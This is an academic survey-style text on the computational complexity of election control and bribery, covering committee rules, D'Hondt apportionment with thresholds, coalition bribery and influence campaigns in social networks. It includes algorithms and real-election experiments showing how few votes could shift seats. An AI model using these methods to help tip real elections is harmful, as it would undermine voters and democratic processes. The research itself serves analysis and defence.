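The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* lists three goals an attacker can have when an election fills several seats: to get certain candidates onto the committee, to keep certain candidates off it, or to obtain a committee that the attacker values as highly as possible. Reshef Meir and co-authors, who began this research in 2008, used the third goal. The attacker assigns each candidate a utility and tries to maximize the winning committee's total utility. This covers the other two goals when they concern a single candidate. An attacker who wants Ben elected gives him utility 1 and everyone else 0, and one who wants to keep him out reverses these values.

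### Controlling a committee election

If each voter names one candidate and the candidates with the most votes win the seats, putting someone on the committee is as easy as making them win under plurality. With more seats, the attacker can ignore more of the strongest rivals. In the election where Ada has 50 votes, Cleo 47, Ben 44 and Dan 20, Ben only has to pass Cleo if there are two seats. The chair can add four of Ben's supporters or delete four of Cleo's, compared with seven additions or 11 deletions when there was one seat. A briber needs to move only two votes from Cleo to Ben.

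The multiwinner version of approval voting elects the candidates with the most approvals. Adding or deleting voters to get a candidate elected is NP-hard, because it is already NP-hard when there is only one seat. *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Yang, 2023) studies a chair who wants certain candidates on every winning committee. It shows that voter control is also NP-hard for most other approval-based rules, including satisfaction approval voting, in which each voter splits one point equally among the candidates they approve of.

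Two of the rules are meant to represent as many voters as possible. The Chamberlin–Courant rule picks the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve of. Proportional approval voting gives a committee 1 point for each voter's first approved member, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and picks the committee with the highest total. Finding a winning committee is NP-hard under both rules, so the chair's problem is hard even if the chair can't change anything and only wants to know whether a candidate is already on every winning committee.

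Yang found an exception in minimax approval voting. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of candidates who are on one but not the other, and the rule elects the committee whose furthest ballot is as close as possible. When the number of seats is fixed, control by deleting voters is easy under this rule, but control by adding voters is NP-hard even with one seat and one registered voter.

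The puzzle with the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147 shows why adding voters is hard. Suppose there is one seat, the registered voter approves of 1, 2 and 3, and for each set there is an unregistered voter who approves of p and the six elements outside the set. Every unregistered ballot is at distance 6 from p and from the elements it includes, but at distance 8 from the three it leaves out. p wins alone only if each element is missing from at least one added ballot, so a chair who can add three voters must find the exact cover.

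A chair who deletes voters can pick a maximum distance and a committee that includes p, then delete every ballot further than that from the committee. Deleting any other ballot could only help the other committees. With a fixed number of seats, there are few enough committees and distances to try them all.

Keeping a candidate out was easy under approval voting with one seat because the chair needed only one rival to catch up. With nine seats, nine rivals must pass the candidate. Suppose that this candidate, d, is tied with the elements 1 to 9, and that each set has an unregistered voter who approves of its three elements. A chair who can add three voters must again find the exact cover to keep d off every winning committee. The problem stays easy when the number of seats is fixed, because the chair can try every group of rivals and, for each group, only needs to know which of its members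 each voter approves of and whether that voter approves of d.

Yang also showed that voter control is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates under all the rules described here, including those whose winners are hard to compute.

### How close a losing candidate came to a seat

Losing candidates may want to know how close they came to being elected, but they can't always tell from the scores. Under Copeland, for example, a candidate who narrowly loses every contest gets the same score as one who loses them all heavily. Some committee rules give scores only to whole committees. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2017), in *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, proposed measuring how close a candidate came by the size of the smallest bribery that would get them elected.

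In their example, with the candidates renamed, nine voters fill two seats by approval voting. Ada has seven approvals, Ben five, Cleo four and Dan one, and ties go in Dan's favour. There are three ways to measure how far Dan is from a seat:

- Adding approvals: he needs four more to draw level with Ben.
- Deleting approvals: Ben has to lose four and Cleo three, so the total is seven.
- Moving approvals from one candidate to another on the same ballot: three moves are enough, two from Ben to Dan and one from Cleo to Dan.

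The first measure depends only on the gap between Dan and the last elected candidate. The second also takes into account that Cleo finished ahead of him without winning a seat. The third depends on the ballots as well, because a voter can move only one approval to Dan.

Under approval voting, simple greedy algorithms compute all three measures. They still work when each addition or deletion has its own price, but the problem of moving approvals becomes NP-hard when each move has its own price. Most of the problems are NP-hard under the other rules that Faliszewski and colleagues studied. Under satisfaction approval voting, adding Dan to a ballot with two approvals gives him a third of a point and cuts the other two candidates from half a point each to a third. The best ballots to change therefore depend on which rivals Dan needs to weaken. Finding the fewest additions Dan needs is NP-hard,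 but a fast algorithm finds a solution that uses at most twice as many.

Hardness is a drawback here, as it is with the margin of victory, but it matters less in small elections. If every change counts equally, all these problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates and also in the number of voters.

### Seats and thresholds

In most parliamentary elections, voters choose parties, and an apportionment method turns the vote totals into seats. The D'Hondt method divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the largest of the resulting numbers. Many countries also have an electoral threshold, often 5% of the vote, and ignore votes for parties below it.

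Suppose that 1,000 voters elect a parliament of 21 seats with a 5% threshold, and that the Blues and Greens plan to govern together.

| | Reds | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 478 | 470 | 52 |
| Seats | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Votes after three Greens switch to the Reds | 481 | 470 | 49 |
| Seats | 11 | 10 | 0 |

The Blues and Greens have a majority of one seat. If a briber persuades three Green voters to switch to the Reds, the Greens fall below the 50-vote threshold and lose their seat. The Reds' votes divided by 11 come to 43.7, more than the Blues' 42.7, so the seat goes to the Reds and gives them a majority. The Reds would win the seat even if the three voters switched to the Blues instead. Without a threshold, the briber would have to move eight votes.

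In *How to Tamper with a Parliament*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) studied a briber who can change a limited number of votes and wants a party to win at least, or at most, a given number of seats. They gave polynomial-time algorithms for this problem under D'Hondt and similar divisor methods, and under the largest-remainder method. The largest-remainder method gives each party its exact share of the seats, rounded down, and then gives the remaining seats to the parties with the largest fractions left over.

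To help a party under D'Hondt, the briber should move every vote the budget allows to that party, which fixes its final total. The algorithm then calculates, for each rival separately, how many votes that rival must lose to be held to each possible number of seats. In the example, the Reds want 11 seats and the briber can move three votes, so the other parties can keep at most ten seats between them. Holding the Blues to nine would take 33 votes, but pushing the Greens below the threshold takes only three. The algorithm fills in a table one party at a time to find the combination that requires the fewest lost votes. The same approach works for adding and deleting voters if the threshold is a fixed number of votes rather than a percentage of the turnout.

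### Elections in several districts

Some countries, such as Poland, apportion seats separately in each district. A briber who wants a party to win a certain total number of seats can compute the price of each possible gain in every district and then choose the cheapest combination, which still takes polynomial time. But Bredereck and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete if the party must end up with more seats than any other, even when the briber only needs to consider up to three seats and three moved votes in each district.

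The proof uses a graph in which each vertex has three neighbours. Each edge represents a party, and each vertex represents a district where the parties for its three edges win one seat each. By moving three votes in a district, the briber can win a seat there for the favoured party and take one from each of these three parties. The budget allows this in k districts. Every edge's party starts with k seats, so the favoured party can finish ahead only if each of those parties loses at least one. The briber must therefore find k vertices that together touch every edge, which is the NP-complete vertex cover problem.

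### Experiments with real elections

Bredereck and colleagues also tested their algorithms on six national elections that used D'Hondt, and compared the best bribery with simple strategies for gaining a seat. One strategy takes votes from all the other parties in proportion to their size. It needed between 1% and 27% more votes than the optimum, averaged over the parties, depending on the country. The gap could be much larger for the strongest party. In the Dutch election of 2023, the simple strategies needed between 5.0 and 6.6 times as many votes as the optimum to win another seat for the Party for Freedom. For most parties, then, a briber could have come close to the optimum without computing it, so making the best attack hard to compute would have given little protection.

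In a second experiment, the researchers varied the threshold and let the briber move 0.25% of the votes to the strongest party. The bribery usually gained that party at most one seat. But when another party was just above the threshold, the gain reached five of the 150 seats in the Netherlands, eight of 183 in Austria and 15 of 120 in Israel, where 0.25% was about 12,000 votes. These peaks don't show what the briber could have gained under the actual rules. Austria's peaks, for example, were at thresholds of 1.87% and 8.10%, but its real threshold is 4%.

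The third experiment merged districts at random. Reducing Poland's 41 districts to 21 multiplied the votes needed per seat gained by 2.4 and the votes needed per seat taken away by 4.2. The effect was less regular elsewhere. In Portugal, merging 22 districts into 12 hardly changed the votes needed per seat taken away. Each figure averages only three random mergers, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact numbers.

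### A second choice for excluded voters

Bredereck and colleagues proposed letting voters rank the parties. If a voter's favourite party misses the threshold, the vote goes to the highest-ranked party that reaches it. They proved that all the bribery problems above become NP-hard with this change, under any method that never gives a party with fewer votes more seats than the strongest party. This holds even with one district and one seat.

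In the proof, many small parties are each one vote short of the threshold, and their voters' second choices help decide which of two large parties wins. Lifting a small party over the threshold keeps its votes, and those of other voters who rank it next, from going to a large party. The briber has to solve the hitting set problem by choosing which small parties to lift so that every group of voters who would otherwise help the rival can support at least one of them.

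Second choices can also defeat an attack without making it harder to compute. If the 49 remaining Green voters in the example rank the Blues second, the Blues finish with 519 votes to the Reds' 481 and win 11 seats, so the briber gains nothing. This protection doesn't depend on P and NP being different. The hardness result does, and it also needs many small parties. With only ten, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations of parties that could pass the threshold.

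### Bribing voters to help a coalition

A briber may care more about which parties govern together than about any one party. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Aumann and Kraus, 2025) models a briber who wants a given coalition to win at least a target share of the seats. The briber may also want a favoured party to hold a minimum share of the coalition's seats. The model ignores rounding, so a party above the threshold gets a share of the seats equal to its share of the votes for all parties above the threshold.

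In one example, X has 35 votes, Y 15 and Z 50, the threshold is 20%, and the briber wants the coalition of X and Y to have at least half the seats. Y is below the threshold, so its votes don't count, and the coalition has only 35 of the 85 counted votes, or 41%. Moving five votes from Z to Y lifts Y to the threshold and gives the coalition 55%. If Z's voters charge 2 each and X's voters charge 1, it is cheaper to move five of X's voters to Y, which gives the coalition exactly half. X then has only 60% of the coalition's seats. If the briber wants X to have at least 61%, the cheapest plan is to move three of X's voters and two of Z's to Y, at a cost of 7.

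The next table shows the complexity of helping a coalition. In the Borda columns, parties win seats in proportion to their Borda points. In coalition shift bribery, the briber can pay voters only to move coalition parties up.

| Type of bribery | Plurality, no threshold | Plurality, threshold | Borda, no threshold | Borda, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per voter | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
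| Coalition shift bribery | polynomial time | NP-hard | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Swap bribery | polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When each voter has a price, bribery is NP-hard under Borda in single-winner elections, because the preferred candidate must at least tie with every rival. In a parliamentary election, a coalition needs only a large enough share of all the points, so without an electoral threshold it doesn't matter how the rest are divided among its opponents. But Borda is an unlikely way to fill a parliament. Bredereck and colleagues point out that a party every voter ranks first would still get few seats. With five parties, it would get 40% of them.

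A threshold makes the problem hard again because votes for a coalition party are wasted unless enough other voters join them. In the hardness proof for plurality, each coalition party needs four votes to enter parliament, and the briber can afford to move each persuadable voter to any one of only three such parties. To make all their votes count, the briber has to divide these voters into groups of four who can support the same party, which is another exact cover problem. Barr and colleagues note that shift bribery under plurality is easy, even with a threshold, when the briber wants to help only one party.

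*Coalition Tactics* added voter control to this model and found that adding or deleting voters to help a coalition takes polynomial time, even with a threshold, a favoured party and different prices for each voter. Once the threshold has excluded the smaller parties, only three vote totals matter to the briber or chair: those of the favoured party, its partners and the opposition. The paper justifies using vote shares on the grounds that seat shares under D'Hondt closely follow them, but a one-seat majority can depend on rounding, which the model leaves out.

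Attacks on the list of parties are harder. Deleting opposition parties can increase the coalition's total share, but deleting coalition parties can't when there is no threshold. Choosing which opposition parties to delete is W[1]-hard in the number deleted. Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, showed that this problem becomes easy if parties and voters have positions on a line and each voter ranks the parties by distance. Adding coalition parties also becomes easy, because the chair never needs to add more than two in any stretch of the line without an opposition party. The leftmost and rightmost additions already win every vote that the ones between them could take from the opposition.

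## Voters who influence other voters

In the models so far, an attack on one voter does not affect the others. In practice, people who decide to vote may bring their families along, and supporters may pass a campaign's message to their friends. Some researchers have therefore let the chair add or delete whole groups of voters at once. Others have studied messages that spread through a social network and change how people vote.

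### Bundles of voters

In CCAV, the chair adds voters one at a time. In *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*, Bulteau, Chen and colleagues (2014) used a bundling function κ to assign each unregistered voter x a bundle κ(x), a set of unregistered voters that includes x. Adding x brings everyone in κ(x) into the election but counts as only one addition. Bundles may overlap, and x may bring y even if y would not bring x. A bundle could represent the people a television advertisement brings out to vote, who may include some of the opponent's supporters.

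Plurality control is easy when voters are independent, but Bulteau and colleagues proved that it becomes NP-hard with bundles, even with two candidates. The puzzle with the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147 can illustrate their proof. Six registered voters support Ada, and nine unregistered voters, one for each element, support Ben. Each set has another unregistered voter, who supports Ada but brings along the Ben supporters for the set's three elements. The chair may add three bundles and wants Ben to tie with Ada.

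| Bundles added | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 123, 456, 789 | 9 | 9 |
| 147, 456, 789 | 9 | 7 |

The second choice fails because the supporters for elements 4 and 7 are each in two of the bundles but can vote only once. Adding Ben's supporters directly does not help either, because in this construction each of them brings two more of Ada's supporters. The chair therefore has to find the exact cover. Nearly all voting rules amount to majority rule when there are two candidates, so the problem is also hard under many rules besides plurality.

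Earlier algorithms for elections with few candidates treated voters with the same ranking as interchangeable. Here, two voters with the same ranking may bring different bundles of voters with them. The problem is again fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates if bundles are anonymous, meaning that voters with the same ranking have the same bundle and always appear together in other voters' bundles.

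### Households and friends

*On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to deleting voters and to destructive goals. The table gives its results for plurality, which are the same for adding and deleting bundles. In a household, every member brings all the others. Bundles are mutual if voter x brings voter y whenever y brings x.

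| Bundles | Making a candidate win | Stopping a candidate from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Households of at most two | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Households of any size | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Mutual, at most three voters | NP-hard, but polynomial time with two candidates | polynomial time |
| Mutual, any size | NP-hard, even with two candidates | NP-hard, even with two candidates |
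| Not always mutual, at most three voters | NP-hard, even with two candidates | NP-hard, even with two candidates |

Choosing which households to add is hard for the same reason as choosing which approval ballots to add. Under plurality, adding a household with one supporter each of Ben and candidates 1, 4 and 7 changes the scores in the same way as adding one approval ballot for all four. A chair who only wants to stop Ada from winning can again consider one rival at a time and add the households that most improve that rival's vote total relative to Ada's.

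Mutual bundles of at most three voters can overlap, but each voter is linked to at most two others, so the links form only paths and cycles. With two candidates, an algorithm can process each path or cycle in stages.

One-way influence removes this simple structure. Suppose Ben is two votes behind Ada and the chair may add six bundles, each with one supporter of Ben and two of Ada. The six bundles bring Ben six votes, so he catches up only if they bring Ada at most four. This requires four Ada supporters, every two of whom share a bundle. In larger elections, the chair has to find a group of a given size in a graph whose points are all joined to one another, which is NP-hard.

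Kellerhals and colleagues proved that control by adding bundles of voters is NP-hard even when there is no limit on the number of bundles added. It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation of the smallest number of bundles needed to succeed, unless P equals NP.

Bulteau and colleagues also considered voters who influence others with similar views. Here, a voter's bundle contains every unregistered voter whose ranking differs from theirs by at most d swaps of neighbouring candidates. Control remains hard under plurality and Condorcet voting even if d is 1 and the votes are single-peaked, although single-peaked votes make control easy when voters are independent.

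The problem becomes easy if the votes are single-crossing, meaning that the voters can line up so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers one stands to the same side of everyone who prefers the other. Each bundle is then an unbroken stretch of the line, and so are Ben's supporters. Under plurality, the chair needs at most two bundles that extend beyond Ben's stretch, one at each end. For each possible choice of these two, the chair only has to cover as much of Ben's stretch as possible with the remaining bundles.

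### A message in a network

*Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017) studies an attacker who spreads a news story or advertisement through a social network. As in earlier work on control and bribery, the attacker has a constructive or destructive goal and a limited budget, and the election uses the plurality rule. However, the attacker cannot be sure whom the message will reach, and so tries to improve the expected result or the chance of winning. Finding the best attack is NP-hard even in simple cases, and the main question is how close a fast algorithm can come to the best result.

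The attacker chooses k voters, called seeds, to receive the message first. In the independent cascade model, each voter who receives the message tries once to pass it on to each neighbour in the network. Each attempt succeeds independently, with a probability specific to that link. The spread ends when nobody new receives the message. Every voter reached moves the favoured candidate up one place in a constructive attack, or the targeted candidate down one place in a destructive attack. The constructive attack resembles shift bribery, except that the attacker pays only for the seeds.

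Suppose that voter 1 supports Ben and voters 2 to 5 support Ada, and that there are no other candidates. The message can spread along these links:

- from voter 1 to voter 2, with probability ½
- from voter 2 to each of voters 3, 4 and 5, with probability ½
- from voter 3 to voter 4, with certainty

The attacker can choose one seed and wants Ben to win, which takes two switched votes.

| Seed | Expected number of switches | Expected change in margin | Chance that Ben wins |
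|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.375 | 2.75 | 44% |
| Voter 2 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 87.5% |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Voter 4 or 5 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

Seeding the message with voter 2 gives Ben the largest expected margin, but seeding it with voter 3 gives him the best chance of winning. A message that starts with voter 2 may reach all of Ada's other supporters, but it has a one-in-eight chance of reaching nobody else. A message that starts with voter 3 always reaches voter 4, so Ben wins 3 to 2.

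To calculate such figures, one can decide in advance whether each link works and keep only those that do. The message then reaches everyone connected to a seed by a path of these links. A large network has too many combinations of working links to check, so algorithms estimate the result from a random sample.

### Diminishing returns

In the example, making voter 4 a seed gains one switch if there are no other seeds. If voter 2 is already a seed, the message has a three-in-four chance of reaching voter 4 anyway, so the expected gain is a quarter of a switch. A function is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if adding an element to a set never increases the function by more than adding it to any of the set's subsets would. Wilder and Vorobeychik proved that with two candidates, the expected change in margin is submodular.

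A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the seed that most improves the expected margin. Because of diminishing returns, each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible result with k seeds. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best result, a fraction that is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The algorithm therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible change in margin. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P equals NP.

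With more than two candidates, Ben's margin also depends on which rival finishes strongest. The message wins Ben votes only from voters who rank him second, and those votes may come from rivals who were not a threat. Wilder and Vorobeychik proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate the best way of spreading these losses among the rivals. But the attacker can largely ignore how the losses are spread. If Ben gains g votes, the strongest rival's score falls by between 0 and g, so the margin improves by between g and 2g. An attacker who greedily maximises Ben's expected votes therefore achieves at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible change in margin.

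Wilder and Vorobeychik prove the 32% guarantee for destructive attacks. For constructive attacks they prove a guarantee of only about 21%, a third of 63%, although the argument above gives 32% for these too.

### Maximising the chance of winning

Adding seeds does not always have diminishing returns for the chance of winning. In the five-voter example, Ben has no chance with only voter 4 or only voter 5 as a seed, but he is certain to win with both. Wilder and Vorobeychik proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible chance, even with two candidates. If every link either always works or never works, Ben's chance with any given set of seeds is either 0 or 1, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would have to find a winning set whenever one exists, which is NP-hard.

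A weaker guarantee is possible when the attacker could win comfortably. The algorithm sets a cap and greedily chooses seeds to maximise the expected number of switches, ignoring any above the cap. It repeats this for every cap from the number of switches needed to the number of voters, and keeps the seeds that give the best chance of winning. Suppose there are two candidates, Ben needs 100 switches, and some set of seeds would produce at least 1,000 with probability 90%. The algorithm then finds seeds that give him at least a 52% chance of winning. If the best seeds could produce only 200 switches with that probability, the guarantee falls to 14%.

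Wilder and Vorobeychik compared their algorithms with an exact optimisation method on four networks of between 1,224 and 2,888 people or blogs. The networks included Facebook friendships and links between political blogs. When maximising the expected margin, the greedy algorithm achieved at least 73% of the exact method's result on average in every setting, and nearly 100% with two candidates. When maximising the chance of winning, it averaged only 40% to 60% of the exact result. In some close elections, it found seeds that gave a 0.1% chance of winning when the exact method found seeds that gave a 99% chance.

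The exact method solved these problems even though they are NP-hard, so their hardness would not have stopped an attacker with good software. The experiment is less informative about how far real messages shift votes, because the researchers gave every link the same 10% chance of success and assigned voters' preferences at random, whereas friends often share political views.

### Other rules and less certain voters

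*Exploiting Social Influence to Control Elections Based on Scoring Rules* (Corò, Cruciani and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which strong influence can move a candidate up several places in a voter's ranking. Each link has a weight, and each voter has a random threshold between 0 and 1. A voter becomes active and starts to influence others when the total weight of the links from active neighbours reaches the threshold. The number of places the favoured candidate moves up is this total weight divided by the threshold, multiplied by a factor for the candidate's current place, and rounded down. For example, a total weight of 0.6, a threshold of 0.25 and a factor of 1 give 2.4, so the candidate moves up two places.

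Corò and colleagues proved that the candidate's expected score has diminishing returns under every scoring rule. The greedy algorithm therefore works for Borda as well as plurality, with the same guarantees for the margin that Wilder and Vorobeychik proved.

In *Election Control through Social Influence with Unknown Preferences* (2019), the attacker knows only the probability that each voter will support each candidate, and messages change these probabilities. *Election Manipulation in Social Networks with Single-Peaked Agents* (2023) places voters and candidates on a line. A message supporting a candidate moves a voter a limited distance towards that candidate, which can leave the voter closest to a rival, who then gains the vote.

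Elections for several seats are harder to influence. *Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence* (2020) proves that approximating the best attack within any factor is NP-hard, for both constructive and destructive goals. The best attack can be approximated within a constant factor in a version where voters choose between parties instead of individual candidates.

### Several messages and stubborn voters

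An attacker may need to spread messages about more than one candidate. *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five voters who all influence one another and an attacker who can plant two news articles. If both articles concern the same candidate, the attacker's favourite can at best tie with a rival at two votes each. If one article praises the favourite and the other attacks that rival, the favourite wins with two votes, and the other three go to three different candidates.

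In this model, each voter scores every candidate and votes for the one with the highest score. An article raises or lowers one candidate's score by one, so some voters take more articles to persuade than others. Suppose the most reluctant voter takes δ articles to win over. If the attacker has a budget of B articles, with B at least δ, a greedy algorithm achieves at least (B − δ + 1)/(2δB) times 63% of the best possible change in margin. With B = 10 and δ = 2, the guarantee is about 14% of the best possible change.

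Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best change when the budget is less than δ and there are at least three candidates. The proof uses an election in which the attacker cannot win anyone over to Ben and can only move votes between Ada and Cleo. For the nine-element puzzle, Ben and Ada start with 15 votes each and Cleo with 13, and the attacker can plant four articles.

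Thirteen of Ada's supporters form a close group, and one article in favour of Cleo makes them all switch to her. Cleo's own supporters are one voter for each set and one for each element. When an article in favour of Ada starts with a set's voter, that voter and the voters for the set's three elements switch to her.

| Articles planted | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 13 |
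| One for Cleo in the close group | 2 | 15 | 26 |
| Also three for Ada, at 123, 456 and 789 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Three for Ada at 147, 456 and 789 instead | 12 | 15 | 16 |

To put Ben ahead, the attacker must first give Cleo the whole group and then move exactly 12 votes back to Ada, which requires the exact cover.

Castiglioni and colleagues are too optimistic when they call their hardness results "positive for democracy" because real electorates probably include people who never change their minds. One such voter is enough to make δ exceed the budget, but an attacker can ignore that voter and work on the others. In the proof, by contrast, the attacker can't win anyone over for Ben, and 13 people switch together after one article.

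Other results in the paper do not depend on stubborn voters. Suppose that there are two candidates, all messages are the same, and some voters switch only after receiving two messages. For these voters, the second message gains more than the first, so returns no longer diminish. Approximating the best attack is then at least as hard as approximately finding the k nodes in a network with the most links among them.

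Castiglioni and colleagues also considered an attacker who runs the network and can hide or create links after others have chosen the seeds and messages. With two candidates and a single kind of message, an attacker who can change any number of links removes every link if the message hurts the favourite and adds every possible link if it helps. If the number of changes is limited, or if there are three or more candidates even without a limit, no fast algorithm is likely to guarantee any constant fraction of the best change in margin. Knowing the best changes for a nearly identical network, such as the one from the previous election, does not make the problem easier in the worst case.

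### Following the majority

People may also adopt the view that most of their friends hold. In *Manipulating Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks* (2017), Robert Bredereck and Edith Elkind studied voters who hold one of two opinions and follow the majority of their neighbours. An attacker can bribe voters, add or delete links, or change the order in which voters update their opinions.

The order in which voters update can change who wins. Suppose five voters are in a line, each linked only to the people next to them, and they support Ben, Ada, Ben, Ada and Ada. If voter 2 updates first, they switch to Ben because both their neighbours support him. Nobody then has a majority of neighbours against them, and Ben wins by 3 to 2. If voter 3 updates first, they switch to Ada because both their neighbours support her. Voter 1, whose only neighbour supports Ada, eventually switches too, and Ada wins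 by 5 to 0. If a briber pays voter 2 to support Ben at the start, Ben wins in any order.

Faliszewski and co-authors extended this approach to full rankings in 2018. As Corò and colleagues describe the model, each node of the network is a cluster of voters who rank the candidates in the same order. Two clusters are linked if their rankings differ by one swap of neighbouring candidates, so the links represent similar opinions instead of friendships.

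### Polls that spread from friend to friend

In an online poll, the social network can determine who votes. *Voter Participation Control in Online Polls* (De, Dey and Sanyal, 2025) studies polls that appear on each participant's page, where the participant's friends can see them and take part. An attacker with a limited budget pays some people not to participate, which also keeps the poll from anyone who could have seen it only through them. The person who starts the poll cannot be bribed. This is control by deleting voters in bundles, where each bundle depends on the network and on who else stays away.

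Suppose a person posts a poll and has two friends, and all three support Ben. One of the friends has four other friends, who all support Ada and can see the poll only through that friend. If everyone takes part, Ada wins 4 to 3. Paying one of her supporters to stay away produces a tie. Paying the friend who links Ada's supporters to the poll to stay away removes one of Ben's votes and all four of Ada's, so Ben wins 2 to 0.

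| Network | Candidates | Making a candidate win | Making a candidate lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Fixed number | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Tree | Any number | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Any network | Two | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A tree is a network without cycles, so the poll can reach each person by only one route. The polynomial-time results also hold for networks of bounded treewidth, which are close to trees in a precise sense. All the hardness results hold even if the attacker has an unlimited budget.

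In a tree, one of Ben's supporters may see the poll only through supporters of several rivals, so Ben cannot keep that vote without letting the rivals keep theirs. An attacker who only wants Ada to lose can choose one rival and compare the two candidates' votes in each branch. On more general networks, the problem is hard even with only two candidates, because cutting off a group may require several people to stay away, and the same person may help to connect several groups.
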